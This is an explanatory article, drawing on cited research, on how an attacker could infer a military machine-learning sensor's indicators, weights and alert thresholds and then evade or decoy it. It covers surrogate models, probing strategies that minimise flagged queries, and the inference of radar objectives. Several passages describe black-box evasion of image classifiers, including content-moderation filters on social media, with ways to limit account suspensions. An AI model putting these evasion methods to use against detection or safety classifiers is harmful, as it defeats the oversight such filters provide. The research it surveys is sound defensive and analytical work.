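# Learning a rival's machine-learning indicators and alert thresholds before attacking its sensors

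## What an attacker would need to know about a machine-learning sensor

Armed forces and intelligence services collect more imagery, radar data and intercepted signals than their analysts can review, so they increasingly use machine learning to review the data first. A sensing model is a machine-learning system that uses sensor data to identify what is present or predict what is about to happen, such as a missile launcher in a clearing or an air force preparing to attack. Project Maven, the best-known early American effort, began in 2017 and first used computer vision to help analysts get through full-motion video. Some video systems produce over 400 gigabytes of data a second, according to *Negative, suppression is VOID* (Strom, 2021), a thesis at the US Marine Corps' staff college.

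A state monitored by a machine-learning sensor system may want to hide from it or make it raise false alarms. Both look easier if the state knows which indicators the model uses and what score triggers an alert. Writers on the subject disagree about whether an attacker needs this knowledge or merely benefits from it. Their disagreement is hard to follow without knowing where in the system each piece of knowledge would matter.

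### From sensor to response

Suppose a radar satellite passes over a forest clearing where a missile launcher stands. The satellite sends out pulses, and software assembles the echoes into a greyscale picture. This technique, synthetic aperture radar (SAR), works at night and through vegetation. Smooth metal and right angles usually appear bright.

A program next reduces the picture to indicators, the measurable quantities that the model uses as input to its judgement. In machine learning these are called features, and together they make up the feature set. In some systems people choose the indicators. Jacob Simpson's *Operations in deception* (2020), an article in the Australian defence journal The Forge, describes a warning system whose features include the number of enemy flights, the movements of naval vessels and detected radar signals. Most image detectors instead use a neural network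 that takes in pixels and forms its own intermediate quantities during training, which its builders often cannot name. It is therefore harder to identify the indicators that an image detector weighs than those used by a system that counts flights.

The model computes a score from the indicators. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, write this score as g(x), where x is the list of indicator values for one object, and get the verdict by comparing g(x) with a cut-off called the decision threshold. A score above the threshold raises an alert.

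The alert is then usually combined with other evidence. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a RAND Corporation report, describes a hypothetical American system that searches for one valuable enemy asset with cameras, SAR and signals intelligence. Separate models analyse each feed, a fusion system combines their detections, and people review the positive ones because they can get through only a small percentage of the feeds. Analysts would therefore review a false alarm, but they might never see a launcher that the models missed.

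Simpson's version of the pipeline adds two algorithms after fusion, one that predicts what the enemy will do and one that recommends a response to the commander. An error early in the chain therefore passes into every later stage. An attacker can often observe only the response, such as a second satellite pass, a drone overhead or a missile. A feedback channel is any means by which an attacker learns whether the target detected something.

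### Why the threshold sits where it does

Imagine that the radar model examines 100,000 image tiles a day and that ten of them contain a launcher. Its score, between 0 and 1, measures how much a tile looks like a launcher and takes no account of how rare launchers are. With invented but plausible error rates, the choice of threshold works out like this:

| Decision threshold | Launchers flagged, out of 10 | False alarms a day | Share of alerts that are real |
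|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 9 | 2,000 | 0.4% |
| 0.80 | 7 | 100 | 7% |
| 0.95 | 4 | 5 | 44% |

Lowering the threshold detects more launchers but also produces many more false alarms. If the reviewers can clear 150 alerts a day, the operators have to set the threshold near 0.80 and accept missing three launchers a day.

Rarity does the damage. Put launchers in 10,000 of the 100,000 tiles and leave the model alone: at a threshold of 0.50 it now flags 9,000 of them against 1,800 false alarms, and 83% of its alerts are real. Decision theory has a general rule for this. If π is the share of tiles with a launcher, an operator who wants the lowest expected cost should alert only when

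A sensor that minimizes expected loss reports a launcher when (probability of this evidence if a launcher is there) ÷ (probability of it if none is) > (loss from a false alarm ÷ loss from a miss) × (1 − π) ÷ π, where π is the probability, before seeing the evidence, that a launcher is there.

If a miss is a thousand times as harmful as a false alarm and one tile in 10,000 contains a launcher, an alert is justified only when the evidence is at least about ten times as likely with a launcher present as without one. If one tile in ten contains a launcher, an alert is justified even when the evidence is a hundred times as likely without one. Preparations for a surprise attack are extremely rare, so there is strong pressure to set a high threshold in a warning system that looks for them, even if its owners greatly fear a miss.

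A high alert threshold makes it easier for an attacker to hide a real launcher but harder to make a decoy that triggers an alert. A launcher that scores 0.86 needs only a little disguise to score below 0.80, but much more to score below 0.50. A plywood decoy has to score above the threshold, so it must look more like a launcher when the threshold is 0.80 than when it is 0.50.

Biggio and colleagues note that a defender can easily thwart an attack sample that barely crosses the threshold by adjusting the threshold slightly. They consider it better to push the sample's score as low as possible, within a limit on how much the sample may change. By that reasoning, the threshold's exact value hardly matters, provided that the attacker can get the score well below it.

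An attacker often cannot stay well below an alert threshold without cutting back the very activity it wants to carry on. Simpson's main example is a rival's model that uses the number of Australian air mobility flights per day as a feature and flags a sudden rise as preparation for attack. An air force that knew the threshold could keep its flights just below it. If the alert comes at 40 flights, a planner who knows the figure can fly 39, but one who knows only that it lies between 25 and 60 must stop at 24 to be sure of avoiding an alert, and so gives up 15 flights a day.

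### The list of things worth knowing

Research on attacking machine learning, which grew up around spam filters and malware detectors, has a standard inventory of what an attacker may know. Maiorca, Biggio and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Detection of Flash Malware*, give it as follows, and allow that the attacker may know each item completely, partly or not at all:

- the training data, meaning the examples from which the model learned;
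- the feature set, meaning how the system maps a real object onto a list of numbers;
- the learning algorithm and the form of its decision function;
- the trained parameters, such as the weight that the finished model gives to each feature.

They add feedback on the classifier's decisions, which an attacker can in some applications use to improve the other four.

A malware detector reads the attacker's file exactly as written, but a military sensor's input also depends on viewing conditions. The attacker therefore needs to know more, starting with viewing geometry and resolution. Zhang and colleagues point out that the hiding party controls neither the angle from which the other side looks nor the scale at which the object appears. For this reason, *VFACamou* (2026), which proposes adversarial camouflage clothing against drones, requires the pattern to keep working as scale and viewpoint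 change continuously. Knowing the sensor's altitude and how it is usually operated would narrow the range of views in which a pattern has to work. That knowledge concerns aircraft and orbits rather than machine learning.

The fusion rule, which sets how many sensors must detect an object to trigger an alert, matters just as much. If an attack has a 90% chance of hiding an object from each of three sensors, independently, and one detection is enough for an alert, the object stays hidden 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If the system requires a majority, the object stays hidden 97% of the time. An attacker who does not know the rule does not know which of these odds applies. The example is also generous to the attacker, since a printed pattern that confuses a camera does not affect a radar. *Understanding Adversarial AI* (Arif, 2025) recommends different and independent kinds of sensor for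 this reason, so that an attack on one channel does not disable the whole system.

Real fusion rules can be stranger than a vote and hard to guess from a list of a car's sensors. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was crossing a road in Arizona with her bicycle. Zhang and colleagues, working from the accident investigators' report, trace part of the failure to a software rule that discarded an object's tracking history every time its classification changed. The pedestrian's classification changed at least six times in the 5.6 seconds before the crash.

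An attacker would also need to know how many alerts the reviewers can clear in a day, what makes them suspicious, and whether they can send a second sensor to look. The update schedule matters too, because everything an attacker learns eventually goes out of date. Zhang and colleagues estimate that developing a countermeasure takes days to weeks and that distributing it as software takes hours. They call the time the defender needs to notice the attack "highly variable", since it depends on luck and on how often someone makes spot checks.

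They also consider it often trivial to update a model against a specific attack once somebody has found it. Araya and King (2022), however, write in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Military Defence and Security*, a paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), that AI systems cannot be "patched" in the traditional sense of information security. Maiorca and colleagues partly resolve this disagreement by distinguishing two kinds of attack. Some attacks use feature values for which the model had few or no training examples, and retraining the model on the attack fixes the problem. Others give the object the same feature values as harmless things, so retraining cannot separate the two and the defender has to find new features that do.

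If that carries over to sensors, the feature set would stay useful to an attacker longest, because the choice of what to measure may outlast several updates, while parameters are outdated by the next one. But it is uncertain whether it does carry over. Maiorca and colleagues attacked Flash files, into which one can inject harmless content at will, and even there they worked mostly on feature values and built only a few working files by hand. Making a steel launcher return the radar features of a timber lorry would be harder. Zhang and colleagues, however, advise the US Department of Defense to protect the parameters and the training data first.

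### White, grey and black boxes

NIST (2025), the American standards institute, classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it. NIST considers this a very strong assumption, useful mainly for testing a system against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about how the model works but may be able to submit inputs and see the results. Grey-box attacks fall between the two. For example, the attacker may know the model's architecture but not its parameters, or may know the feature representation and have data similar to the training data.

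Researchers do not always use these labels as NIST's taxonomy defines them. Maiorca and colleagues call an attack "black-box" when the attacker knows the feature set and the learning algorithm but lacks the training data and the trained model, which NIST would call grey. Queries are a bigger problem for anyone thinking about military sensors. NIST describes black-box attacks as the most practical kind because they use interfaces open to any normal user, such as a commercial cloud service that returns a label for every picture, and it reports that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. *ColorFD* (2026), a black-box method for making patches against detectors in remote-sensing images, needs only the detection results that the target returns. An attacker has no access to those results from a rival's reconnaissance satellite, so a method can be black-box in the technical sense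 and still depend on feedback the attacker cannot get. A probe, an input that the attacker presents in order to learn from the reaction, may also mean driving a real vehicle into the open and waiting to see what happens.

Without such a channel, the attacker can build a surrogate model, which is trained to imitate the target. He develops the attack on the surrogate, which he knows fully, and then tries it on the real system. An attack that also succeeds there is said to transfer. Maiorca and colleagues distinguish two cases of limited knowledge. The attacker may lack the training data and gather a substitute set, or he may have the data and guess at the learning algorithm. In the first case, any feedback from the target helps him relabel the substitute examples so that the surrogate also learns the target's mistakes.

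Earlier studies cited by NIST found that attacks can transfer from a surrogate to the target because models trained for the same task tend to have overlapping decision boundaries. Success also depends on how vulnerable the target is and how complex the surrogate is. Biggio and colleagues point out that a search on the surrogate can reach combinations of feature values that hardly ever occur, where neither model had much data and the two may classify the same sample differently. The attacker cannot be confident that a sample from such a region will get past the real system. They propose staying close to the values of known harmless examples, which requires changing the object more. An attacker who imitates ordinary traffic therefore relies less on the accuracy of the surrogate and more on knowing what ordinary traffic looks like.

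Much current work on physical attacks still assumes that the attacker has full knowledge of the model. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) assumes an attacker who knows the detector's architecture, parameters and loss function, and tests only whether the printed pattern still works outdoors. This is a sensible way to isolate one difficulty, but it does not address how an attacker would obtain the parameters.

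### Hiding, decoying and poisoning

Evasion means altering the sensor's input so that the model misses a real target. A decoy attack presents something harmless so that the model raises an alert. Both leave the model unchanged, whereas poisoning corrupts its training data.

Mathematically, evasion is a constrained search for the version of an object with the lowest estimated score, among all versions within some distance of the original. The distance represents cost or loss of function. For example, enough concrete would hide a launcher but also make it unusable. The search produces a list of feature values, which the attacker must then turn into a physical object. Zhang and colleagues rule out tampering with the pixels directly, since an intruder with enough access to the defender's network to do that could do much more damage. That leaves paint, stickers and reflective surfaces for cameras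 and radars, and altered transmissions for signals intelligence. The change must work against every sensor that might trigger an alert, for as long as the object is under observation.

A decoy may need to fool only one sensor at one moment, which is less than hiding requires, but the alarm it sets off brings a human reviewer and perhaps a second sensor. A decoy meant to convince must pass both. Decoys meant to swamp the reviewers can all fail inspection as long as there are enough of them, and the attacker then wants to know the reviewers' capacity at least as much as the model's threshold. Using decoys also has a drawback that evasion lacks, since each exposed decoy gives the defender a labelled training example. Zhang and colleagues mention this in a note but leave decoys out of their analysis, so their findings about what an attacker must know apply only to hiding.

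### Three views of whether reconnaissance comes first

Zhang and colleagues say that to maximise an attack's success rate, the adversary "must perform reconnaissance and obtain information about the capabilities and design" of the target system. In RAND's summary of the study, they call many attacks operationally infeasible to design and deploy, partly "because of high knowledge requirements". Elsewhere, however, they write that an adversary can develop effective attacks without knowing the model, and in their own laboratory test lack of knowledge made attacks only modestly less effective. They think building a good surrogate is hard, and they would deny the adversary information mostly because each missing piece makes him spend more money and time.

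Simpson's article makes the plainest case for collecting this information. He wants the Australian Defence Force to direct intelligence effort at understanding and manipulating an adversary's algorithm design or training data, and to rehearse its tactics against a simulated copy of the enemy's system if it can learn enough about how the original was built. His argument about training data is stronger than his flight-counting example. Nobody has real data on wars that have not happened, so much of the training data for a warning system must come from simulations, which depend on what the rival's analysts believe about Australia. Intelligence services already try to find out what those beliefs are. However, the article tests none of this, and the flight-counting example assumes that spies have obtained both the indicator and the threshold, and that neither has changed since.

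Araya and King take the opposite view, warning in their section on *Adversarial Attacks* that an adversary can affect a model without knowing it in detail or seeing its training data. They present this as a general fact about machine learning and cite no trial on a military sensor. The newer *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) gives the claim some support. It reports that vehicle camouflage generated with two known detectors cut a standard accuracy measure by at least 47.1% on detectors not used in the design. However, the designers knew that the target was an image-based vehicle detector, which a real attacker would have to find out or assume. Araya and King also want trained models "carefully protected", which would make little sense if knowing the model didn't help an attacker.

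On the third view, the algorithm mostly doesn't matter. Nets, smoke, dummy vehicles and noise worked against human observers, and they degrade the data before any model scores it. RAND researchers also support this view. They judge "tried-and-true nonadversarial techniques" often cheaper, more practical and more effective than attacks tailored to a neural network, and in their audio tests some crude distortions of a recording did more harm than a sophisticated attack. They see no operational reason to use a subtle radar signal that fools only the software when an emitter might fool both the software and the analyst.

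But an emitter of that kind needs highly accurate tracking of the radar it is meant to deceive. Hiding a vehicle in the radar shadow of a hill works only from certain angles, and the hider has to know when the satellite will be at one of them. An attacker who uses ordinary deception therefore still has to learn about the sensor, even though he doesn't have to learn the algorithm.

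## Theory: what can be inferred from when a detector reacts

In the simplest case, the target has one indicator and a fixed threshold, like the rival's model that counts an air force's flights per day. The count runs from 1 to 100, and the model issues an alert whenever the count reaches the threshold. The air force knows what the model counts but not the threshold, and each day of flying serves as a probe. For now, we assume the air force always finds out whether the alert went off.

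The fastest method is to halve the range of possible thresholds each day. The air force flies 50 sorties, and the next day it flies 25 if that raised an alert and 75 if it didn't. This takes at most seven days, because seven yes-or-no answers can distinguish 128 cases. If the threshold is very low, though, all seven probes raise an alert. The most discreet method is to start at one sortie and add one each day. This raises only one alert, on the day the count reaches the threshold, but it may take 100 days.

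An air force willing to raise two alerts needs at most 14 days. It begins with 14 flights. If they raise an alert, the threshold lies somewhere from 1 to 14, and the 13 remaining days are enough to climb from 1 to 13 one flight at a time. If nothing happens, it goes up by 13 to 27, which leaves 12 days to search the gap should the alert come there, then by 12 to 39, and so on. Each stride is one flight shorter than the last because one day fewer remains, and 14 + 13 + … + 1 comes to 105, enough to cover the scale. In general, n probes of which at most k raise an alert can search C(n,1) + C(n,2) + … + C(n,k) steps, where C(n,j) is the number of ways of choosing j things out of n. For 100 steps the formula gives:

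| Alerts the prober will accept | Probes needed at most |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 14 |
| 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 8 |
| 5 | 7 |

Accepting a second alert saves 86 days. Accepting three more after that saves only another seven.

An air force that only wants to stay hidden can learn mostly from probes that raise no alert, and it may not have to find the threshold. If it reaches 35 flights without an alert, it can stop there, knowing that 35 is safe, though it may be giving up a few flights. Someone building decoys needs at least one alert, because only an alert shows that a decoy scores high enough. Getting no alert, however many times, shows only that the versions tried so far did not. He also has to hope that the defender doesn't closely inspect the decoy that raised the alert.

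### The price of a flagged probe

Puzzle books know this search as the egg-dropping problem: find the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall while breaking as few eggs as possible. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, applied it to attacks on image filters, such as the ones that keep pornography off social media. Earlier researchers had rated such attacks by the total number of probes. A platform hardly notices a harmless upload, though, and may suspend an account over a few forbidden ones, so Debenedetti and colleagues count the two separately:

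cost = (all probes × cost of any probe) + (flagged probes × extra cost of being flagged)

The existing attacks did poorly by this measure. At least half of their probes were flagged, and for one attack the share was 84% (3,843 out of 4,555). The attacker starts with a picture that the filter flags and another that it lets through. The decision boundary lies somewhere on the line between them. The attack measures the distance to the boundary, changes direction slightly, and checks whether the boundary is now closer, repeating this until it finds a version of the flagged picture that passes with only a small change. Most attacks measure the distance by repeatedly halving the segment that contains the boundary, so about half of those probes land on the flagged side.

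Debenedetti and colleagues replaced the halving with a walk from the harmless picture towards the forbidden one, stopping at the first flag. With steps of a thousandth of the distance, a single flagged probe yields about ten bits instead of two. They also tried a two-stage walk with equal strides, which on a scale of 100 steps would take up to 20 probes. Shrinking strides would take up to 14, but equal strides are simpler to run.

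The reduction in flagged probes depends heavily on the attack. For an attack that limits the largest change to any single pixel, the new search cut flagged probes by a factor of 2.1 to 2.5 but needed two to three times as many unflagged ones. Among attacks that limit the overall change to the picture, the version that raised the fewest flags cut flagged probes by a factor of only 1.5 to 1.8, compared with the attack it was built on, and needed 350 to 1,400 times as many unflagged ones. For an older, less efficient attack of the same class, flagged probes fell by a factor of 7.3, but it still raised more flags than that version and needed about 350 times as many unflagged probes as before. In a test on 200 images against a commercial filter, the modified pixel-limited attack needed 311 probes, 79 of them flagged, while the original needed 225, 172 of them flagged. Under a rule like Facebook's,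 which restricts an account after seven violations, an attacker would need about 12 accounts instead of 25.

Each unflagged probe uses few resources, but they add up. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, object that some of these discreet attacks make around a million unflagged probes for every 100 flagged ones. They calculate that on a platform that allows 2,400 posts a day, the flagged probes would use up ten accounts and the unflagged ones about 400. Their own search takes as an input how many times as bad a flagged probe is for the attacker as an unflagged one. If that ratio is c, the attacker splits the remaining range in the proportion 1 to c instead of in half. An air force for which an alert is nine times as bad as a day without one would start at 10 flights, a tenth of the way up. If that raised no alert, it would go to 19, a tenth of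 the way through the remaining 90. With c = 1 the method is ordinary halving, and as c grows without limit it becomes the climb in single steps.

Salmani and colleagues prove that, if the boundary is equally likely to lie anywhere along the path, the expected cost of this search is lower than that of halving by a factor that grows with the logarithm of c + 1. In their test with c = 1,000, halving cost about two and a half times as much. They also adapted the search for a better direction by shifting the trial points toward the unflagged side of the boundary and giving the rarer flagged points more weight. On 500 photographs, the gains were slight when c was 2 or 5. When c was 100 or 1,000, the attack succeeded with changes about 40% smaller for the same total cost.

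A state that probes a rival's sensors faces the same trade-off on worse terms. Unlike a Facebook user, it cannot open a new account. The first alert may also do it more harm than all the later ones together, because the defender learns that somebody is experimenting and, by looking for the pattern, may recognise the probing itself. A Facebook user can estimate the ratio c from the published rules, but for the state c depends on what the rival would do after an alert, which is one of the things the state is trying to find out.

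An attacker can avoid the trade-off by using a surrogate. Debenedetti and colleagues note that such an attack makes no probes before the attempt itself, though it succeeds less often. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) calls reconnaissance a necessary step for all evasion attacks, but the apparent disagreement is mostly about what counts as reconnaissance. An attacker with a surrogate sends no probes, but he has found out or guessed what task the target performs and what kind of data it uses. If he wants to train the surrogate on the target's own answers, he needs flagged examples, and must again send probes that the target flags.

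### Several indicators at once

Few warning models count a single thing. The simplest kind with several indicators adds them up and raises an alert when

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ t

where each x is the value of an indicator, each w is its weight, and t is the threshold. Take an invented model that gives 2 points for every flight, half a point for every radio transmission and 5 points for every ship at sea, and raises an alert at 190. On a day with 30 flights, 120 transmissions and 6 ships the score is 150, which is 40 short.

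If a prober raises one indicator at a time while holding the others still, an alert might come after 20 extra flights, 80 extra transmissions or 8 extra ships. A heavier weight means a smaller increase triggers the alert, so the weights must be in the proportion 1/20 to 1/80 to 1/8, or 4 to 1 to 10. One threshold search per indicator therefore reveals the relative weights of all the indicators. With 30 indicators on 100-step scales, searching by halving takes up to 210 probes. Raising each indicator one step at a time would trigger 30 alerts, one per indicator.

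An attacker often doesn't need to work out the whole filter. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) studied how many probes it takes to find the least burdensome change that gets an object past it. If the model adds up its indicators and the burdens of changing them also add up, the best choice is to change only the indicator that lowers the score most per unit of burden. The air force in the example can shed 40 points by cutting 20 flights or 80 transmissions, and it would probably rather keep the flights. Lowd and Meek proved that the number of probes grows only moderately (as a polynomial) with the number of indicators. If the indicators can take any value, the attacker can get as close as he likes to the least burdensome change. If they are only present or absent, like the words in an e-mail, and each is equally burdensome to change, he is guaranteed to find a change with at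 most twice the minimum burden.

Nelson and colleagues (2012), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, extended the result to models with a curved boundary, as long as either the flagged or the unflagged region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. One example is a detector that treats a rounded cluster of ordinary days as normal and everything outside it as suspicious. They proved that an attacker can find a way past such a model that changes the intended attack nearly as little as possible, using a polynomial number of probes and without reconstructing the boundary. This is the best theoretical support for the view that an attacker doesn't need to know most of the settings.

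Both proofs assume, however, that the attacker knows what the indicators are, can present any combination of values he likes, and always gets a correct answer. A spammer who has an account with the target's mail provider comes fairly close to that position. An air force can't send out eight extra ships on a day of its choosing as a test, and it won't think of trying if it doesn't know that the rival counts ships. The theorems show that the weights and the threshold are easy to get around once the attacker has the feature set and a good feedback channel, but they don't cover how he gets those.

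### What the reactions leave undetermined

An attacker can't learn some facts about a model however long he watches it. The clearest example is the overall scale of the weights and threshold. If they were all twice as large in the example, the model would raise exactly the same alerts, so no experiment could tell the two versions apart. This doesn't hinder the attacker, because he only needs to know which days raise an alert and has no use for the number 190 by itself.

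Two other gaps can ruin an attack. Suppose the air force has never probed deliberately and has only its own routine to go by. Every flight has come with four transmissions, there have always been six ships at sea, and the rival has gone on alert whenever there were 40 flights or more. The invented model fits this record. So does a model that counts only flights, and so does one that counts only transmissions. They part company as soon as the air force does something new:

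| Model that fits the record | 50 flights in radio silence | 39 ordinary flights and two extra ships |
|---|---|---|
| 2 per flight, ½ per transmission, 5 per ship; alert at 190 | quiet (130) | alert (196) |
| 4 per flight, nothing else; alert at 160 | alert (200) | quiet (156) |
| 1 per transmission, nothing else; alert at 160 | quiet (0) | quiet (156) |

Flights and transmissions always rose and fell together, so the air force can infer only their combined effect on the score. The number of ships never changed, so its contribution to the score can't be separated from the threshold. Neither gap matters while the air force keeps to its routine. But preparing for an attack breaks that routine almost by definition, and that is when the air force needs to predict how the model will react.

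Deliberate probing helps because the prober can separate indicators that normally occur together, for example by flying for a few days in radio silence. He can't do this for an indicator he has never thought of. With an image detector, he has no list of indicators to vary, because even its builders cannot always name the intermediate quantities it computes. He can still find images that the detector misses, but he won't know which property of the image caused the miss or whether it will still work in another season.

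### When the answers are unreliable

The reasoning so far assumes that every probe gets a correct answer, but real reactions are noisier. The same vehicle may score above the threshold on a clear day and below it in rain, and a drone may appear overhead for unrelated reasons.

Suppose one answer in five is wrong. A prober who finds the threshold by repeatedly halving the range needs seven correct answers in a row, and the chance of that is 0.8 to the seventh power, or 21%. If he repeats each probe five times and goes by the majority, the search takes 35 probes and succeeds 66% of the time. With nine repetitions it takes 63 probes and succeeds 87% of the time. In practice the errors would cluster near the threshold, where small changes in the weather can change the answer, so a prober can find the rough area with few probes and needs most of the repetition for the last few steps. An attacker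 who can accept a safety margin may not need those steps.

Repetition works because the errors are random, but the defender's silence may not be. A reaction is fairly good evidence that the model detected something, but silence is much weaker evidence that it didn't. An analyst may have dismissed the alert, a commander may have decided to wait, or the defender may have kept quiet on purpose to hide what his sensors can do.

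This is especially damaging to the discreet method. If the defender visibly responds to only three alerts in ten, and the prober raises the number of flights by one each day until he sees a response, he will have raised 3.3 alerts on average by then while believing he has raised one. He will also put the threshold more than two flights too high, which is the dangerous direction for someone who wants to hide.

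He can allow for this if he knows how often the defender responds. Suppose he thinks a given activity has an even chance of being above the threshold. If the defender responds to three alerts in ten, independently each time, one day without a response lowers that chance to 41%, and nine such days lower it to 4%. Now add a one-in-ten chance that the defender has a policy of never responding to this kind of alert. The chance that the model has been detecting him all along then never falls below 9%, however long he keeps probing. A second feedback channel could settle the remaining doubt. American intelligence had one in the 1960s, when Project PALLADIUM fed false targets to Soviet radars while eavesdroppers listened to the operators.

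The problem also arises in civilian settings. Eykholt and colleagues examine a published attack on a model that looks for suspicious access to hospital patients' records. The attacker in that paper is a doctor or nurse who knows the model fully. Eykholt and colleagues ask how such a person would obtain the model or see its output, since the alerts would presumably go to IT staff. The published attack also had a version in which the insider knew only about 30% of the week's access log, or nearly 25,000 entries. By comparison, a doctor who saw 20 patients a day for seven days would know of 140. With the partial log, the attack hid the record access that mattered 70% of the time, compared with 77% with the full log. It hid the extra requests made as cover only 25% of the time, compared with 100% with the full log, and those requests could expose the intruder even when the main access stayed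 hidden.

### Radars that adapt to what they see

An outsider has nothing to observe from a camera until somebody acts on its pictures. A radar, however, has to transmit, and some modern radars, called cognitive radars, change their transmissions according to what they have just detected. They may spend longer on one target, return to it sooner, or switch to a pulse shape that measures speed better. A target with a suitable receiver can record these reactions, and the radar's owner cannot suppress them without giving up the benefit of adapting.

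In *Identifying Cognitive Radars* (2019), Krishnamurthy, Angley and colleagues asked what a target could learn from these reactions. The target, say a group of drones, chooses its manoeuvres and records how the radar responds. It then tries to work out whether the radar is optimising anything and, if so, to estimate the objective in order to predict what the radar will do next. The method comes from the theory of revealed preference, which economists use to test, from prices and purchases alone, whether a consistent set of preferences could explain what a shopper buys.

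For a radar that divides its beam between several drones, the purchases are slices of beam time. The price of a slice is how precisely the radar can predict that drone's position before measuring it. The more steadily a drone flies, the easier it is to predict and the higher its price, so the drones can set the prices by how they fly.

Suppose the radar has 10 units to allocate. On Monday, each slice of beam time takes 2 units for drone A, which flies steadily, and 1 unit for drone B, which flies erratically. The radar gives four slices to A and two to B. On Tuesday the drones swap roles, and the radar gives two slices to A and four to B. Tuesday's allocation would have taken only 8 units on Monday, so Monday's must score higher on the radar's objective, but Monday's would also have taken only 8 units on Tuesday, so Tuesday's must score higher. No objective that rises with beam time fits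 both days. If the radar had instead given six slices to the erratic drone and two to the steady one each day, each allocation would have needed 14 units on the other day, and there would be no contradiction.

Afriat's theorem, a result from the 1960s, turns this into a complete test. If α is the list of prices on a given day and β the list of purchases, an objective that explains all the data exists exactly when one can find numbers φ and λ for every day, with each λ above zero, such that

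φₛ ≤ φₖ + λₖ αₖ·(βₛ − βₖ) for every pair of days k and s.

Here φₖ is the value of day k's purchases, and λₖ is the value of a little more budget on that day. A computer can quickly check whether such numbers exist and, if they do, use them to estimate the objective.

As with the weights and threshold, the data do not fully determine the estimate. In the monograph *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, Krishnamurthy (2025) explains that the data only narrow the objective to a set of possibilities, and that any rescaling that preserves the ranking fits equally well. He therefore considers a single best guess of little use. The attacker can instead get a set of responses that the radar might make to a new manoeuvre, all consistent with its past behaviour. That may be enough for someone who wants to avoid the beam or jam it.

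Afriat's theorem and its extension to more complicated budgets are mathematically exact, but a real radar may not fit their assumptions. The evidence from Krishnamurthy and colleagues is simulated. In one example, a simulated radar responded to 50 random probes while maximising one of three objectives, and its responses passed the test every time. A radar that responded at random failed with high probability. In each case, the drones had perfect measurements of the radar's responses and full information about how its tracking filter worked and what form its budget took. In an actual encounter, the attacker would have to find out the form of the budget through reconnaissance.

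Noisy measurements can make an optimising radar fail the test. The same researchers prove that their statistical version of the test wrongly rejects an optimising radar no more often than a rate chosen in advance. They have no such guarantee for the opposite mistake, concluding that a radar has an objective when it has none. In simulations with three targets and 20 rounds, that mistake became more common as the noise grew, and choosing the manoeuvres better made it substantially rarer. The researchers could not analyse the case where both sides' measurements of each other are noisy, which is normal in the field.

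A target can also try to infer the radar's current estimate of its position and the uncertainty in that estimate, which together show how well the radar is tracking it. Because the target knows its true position, it can work backwards from the radar's actions to the estimate, a procedure called inverse filtering. *Adversarial Radar Inference* (2020) treats recovering the radar's objective as the next step. The objective indicates what the radar is likely to do in response to its estimate.

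A radar's objective determines where it looks and how intensively, but it is not a decision threshold. A different model later in the processing chain may judge whether a blip is a bomber. Krishnamurthy also studies detectors more directly relevant to thresholds, which keep collecting evidence until they are sure enough to stop and decide. From their decisions, an observer can try to reconstruct the detector's relative costs of waiting and stopping, which determine the point at which it decides.

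His monograph also includes a theorem for groups of radars. A target that can intercept a network's combined power, plus part of what each radar emits, can test whether the radars' behaviour fits a coordinated plan. This is a first step towards learning how a network divides its work, though it doesn't reveal how many radars must agree before anyone raises an alarm.

### A radar that hides its objective

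All of this assumes that the radar responds in its own best interest. Krishnamurthy and colleagues acknowledge that a radar whose operators know about the probing might deliberately choose worse responses to confuse the prober, and that their analysis leaves out this case.

Krishnamurthy later studies the problem from the radar's side, including in *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which describes how a radar can hide its objective from a prober. The prober's inequalities define a region of possible objectives, and if the true one lies well inside it, the prober can identify it with some confidence. The radar therefore alters its responses to move the true objective towards the edge of the region, where it barely satisfies the inequalities. A setting controls how far it moves, from 0, where the radar behaves normally, to 1, where the true objective lies exactly on the boundary.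 Among the responses that achieve the chosen shift, the radar looks for those that reduce its performance least.

An analyst who wants a single estimate might take the centre of the region, one of the choices Krishnamurthy lists for ordinary cases, but for a masked radar that estimate would be wrong. However, masking requires the radar to know the probes and the test the other side is using, and the optimisation is hard enough that a computer can find only a locally good solution. The claim that small sacrifices in performance can significantly hide the objective rests on numerical examples, not a theorem.

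When a radar masks its objective, Afriat's test still gives a correct answer about the data, but the data now include responses that the radar chose because of the test. The prober therefore cannot tell from a passed test alone whether he has found the radar's real objective or one that its designers wanted him to find.

### When secrecy costs the defender

Work on strategic classification gives a defender reason to hesitate before keeping everything secret, even when inference is this uncertain. The field studies how to classify people who change their behaviour to get a better result, as loan applicants do when they pay off a credit card before applying. Most papers assume that the applicants know the rule. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) instead assumes that they learn it as best they can from examples.

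"Strategic Classification in the Dark" defines the price of opacity as the error rate of a secret rule minus that of a published one, where both rules allow for gaming. It also proves a sufficient condition for this difference to be positive, in which case a lender, for example, would make fewer errors by publishing its rule.

Suppose, for example, that a bank wants to lend to everyone whose true score is 60 or more. Applicants are willing and able to raise their scores by up to 10 points, so the bank sets the threshold at 70. If the threshold is public, applicants between 60 and 69 raise their scores to 70 and pass, while those below 60 still fail. If the threshold is secret, applicants might guess from their friends' experience that it is 65. Those between 60 and 64 then raise their scores only to 65, and those between 65 and 69 do nothing. The bank rejects both groups, although it wanted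 to lend to them, because they didn't know what score they needed.

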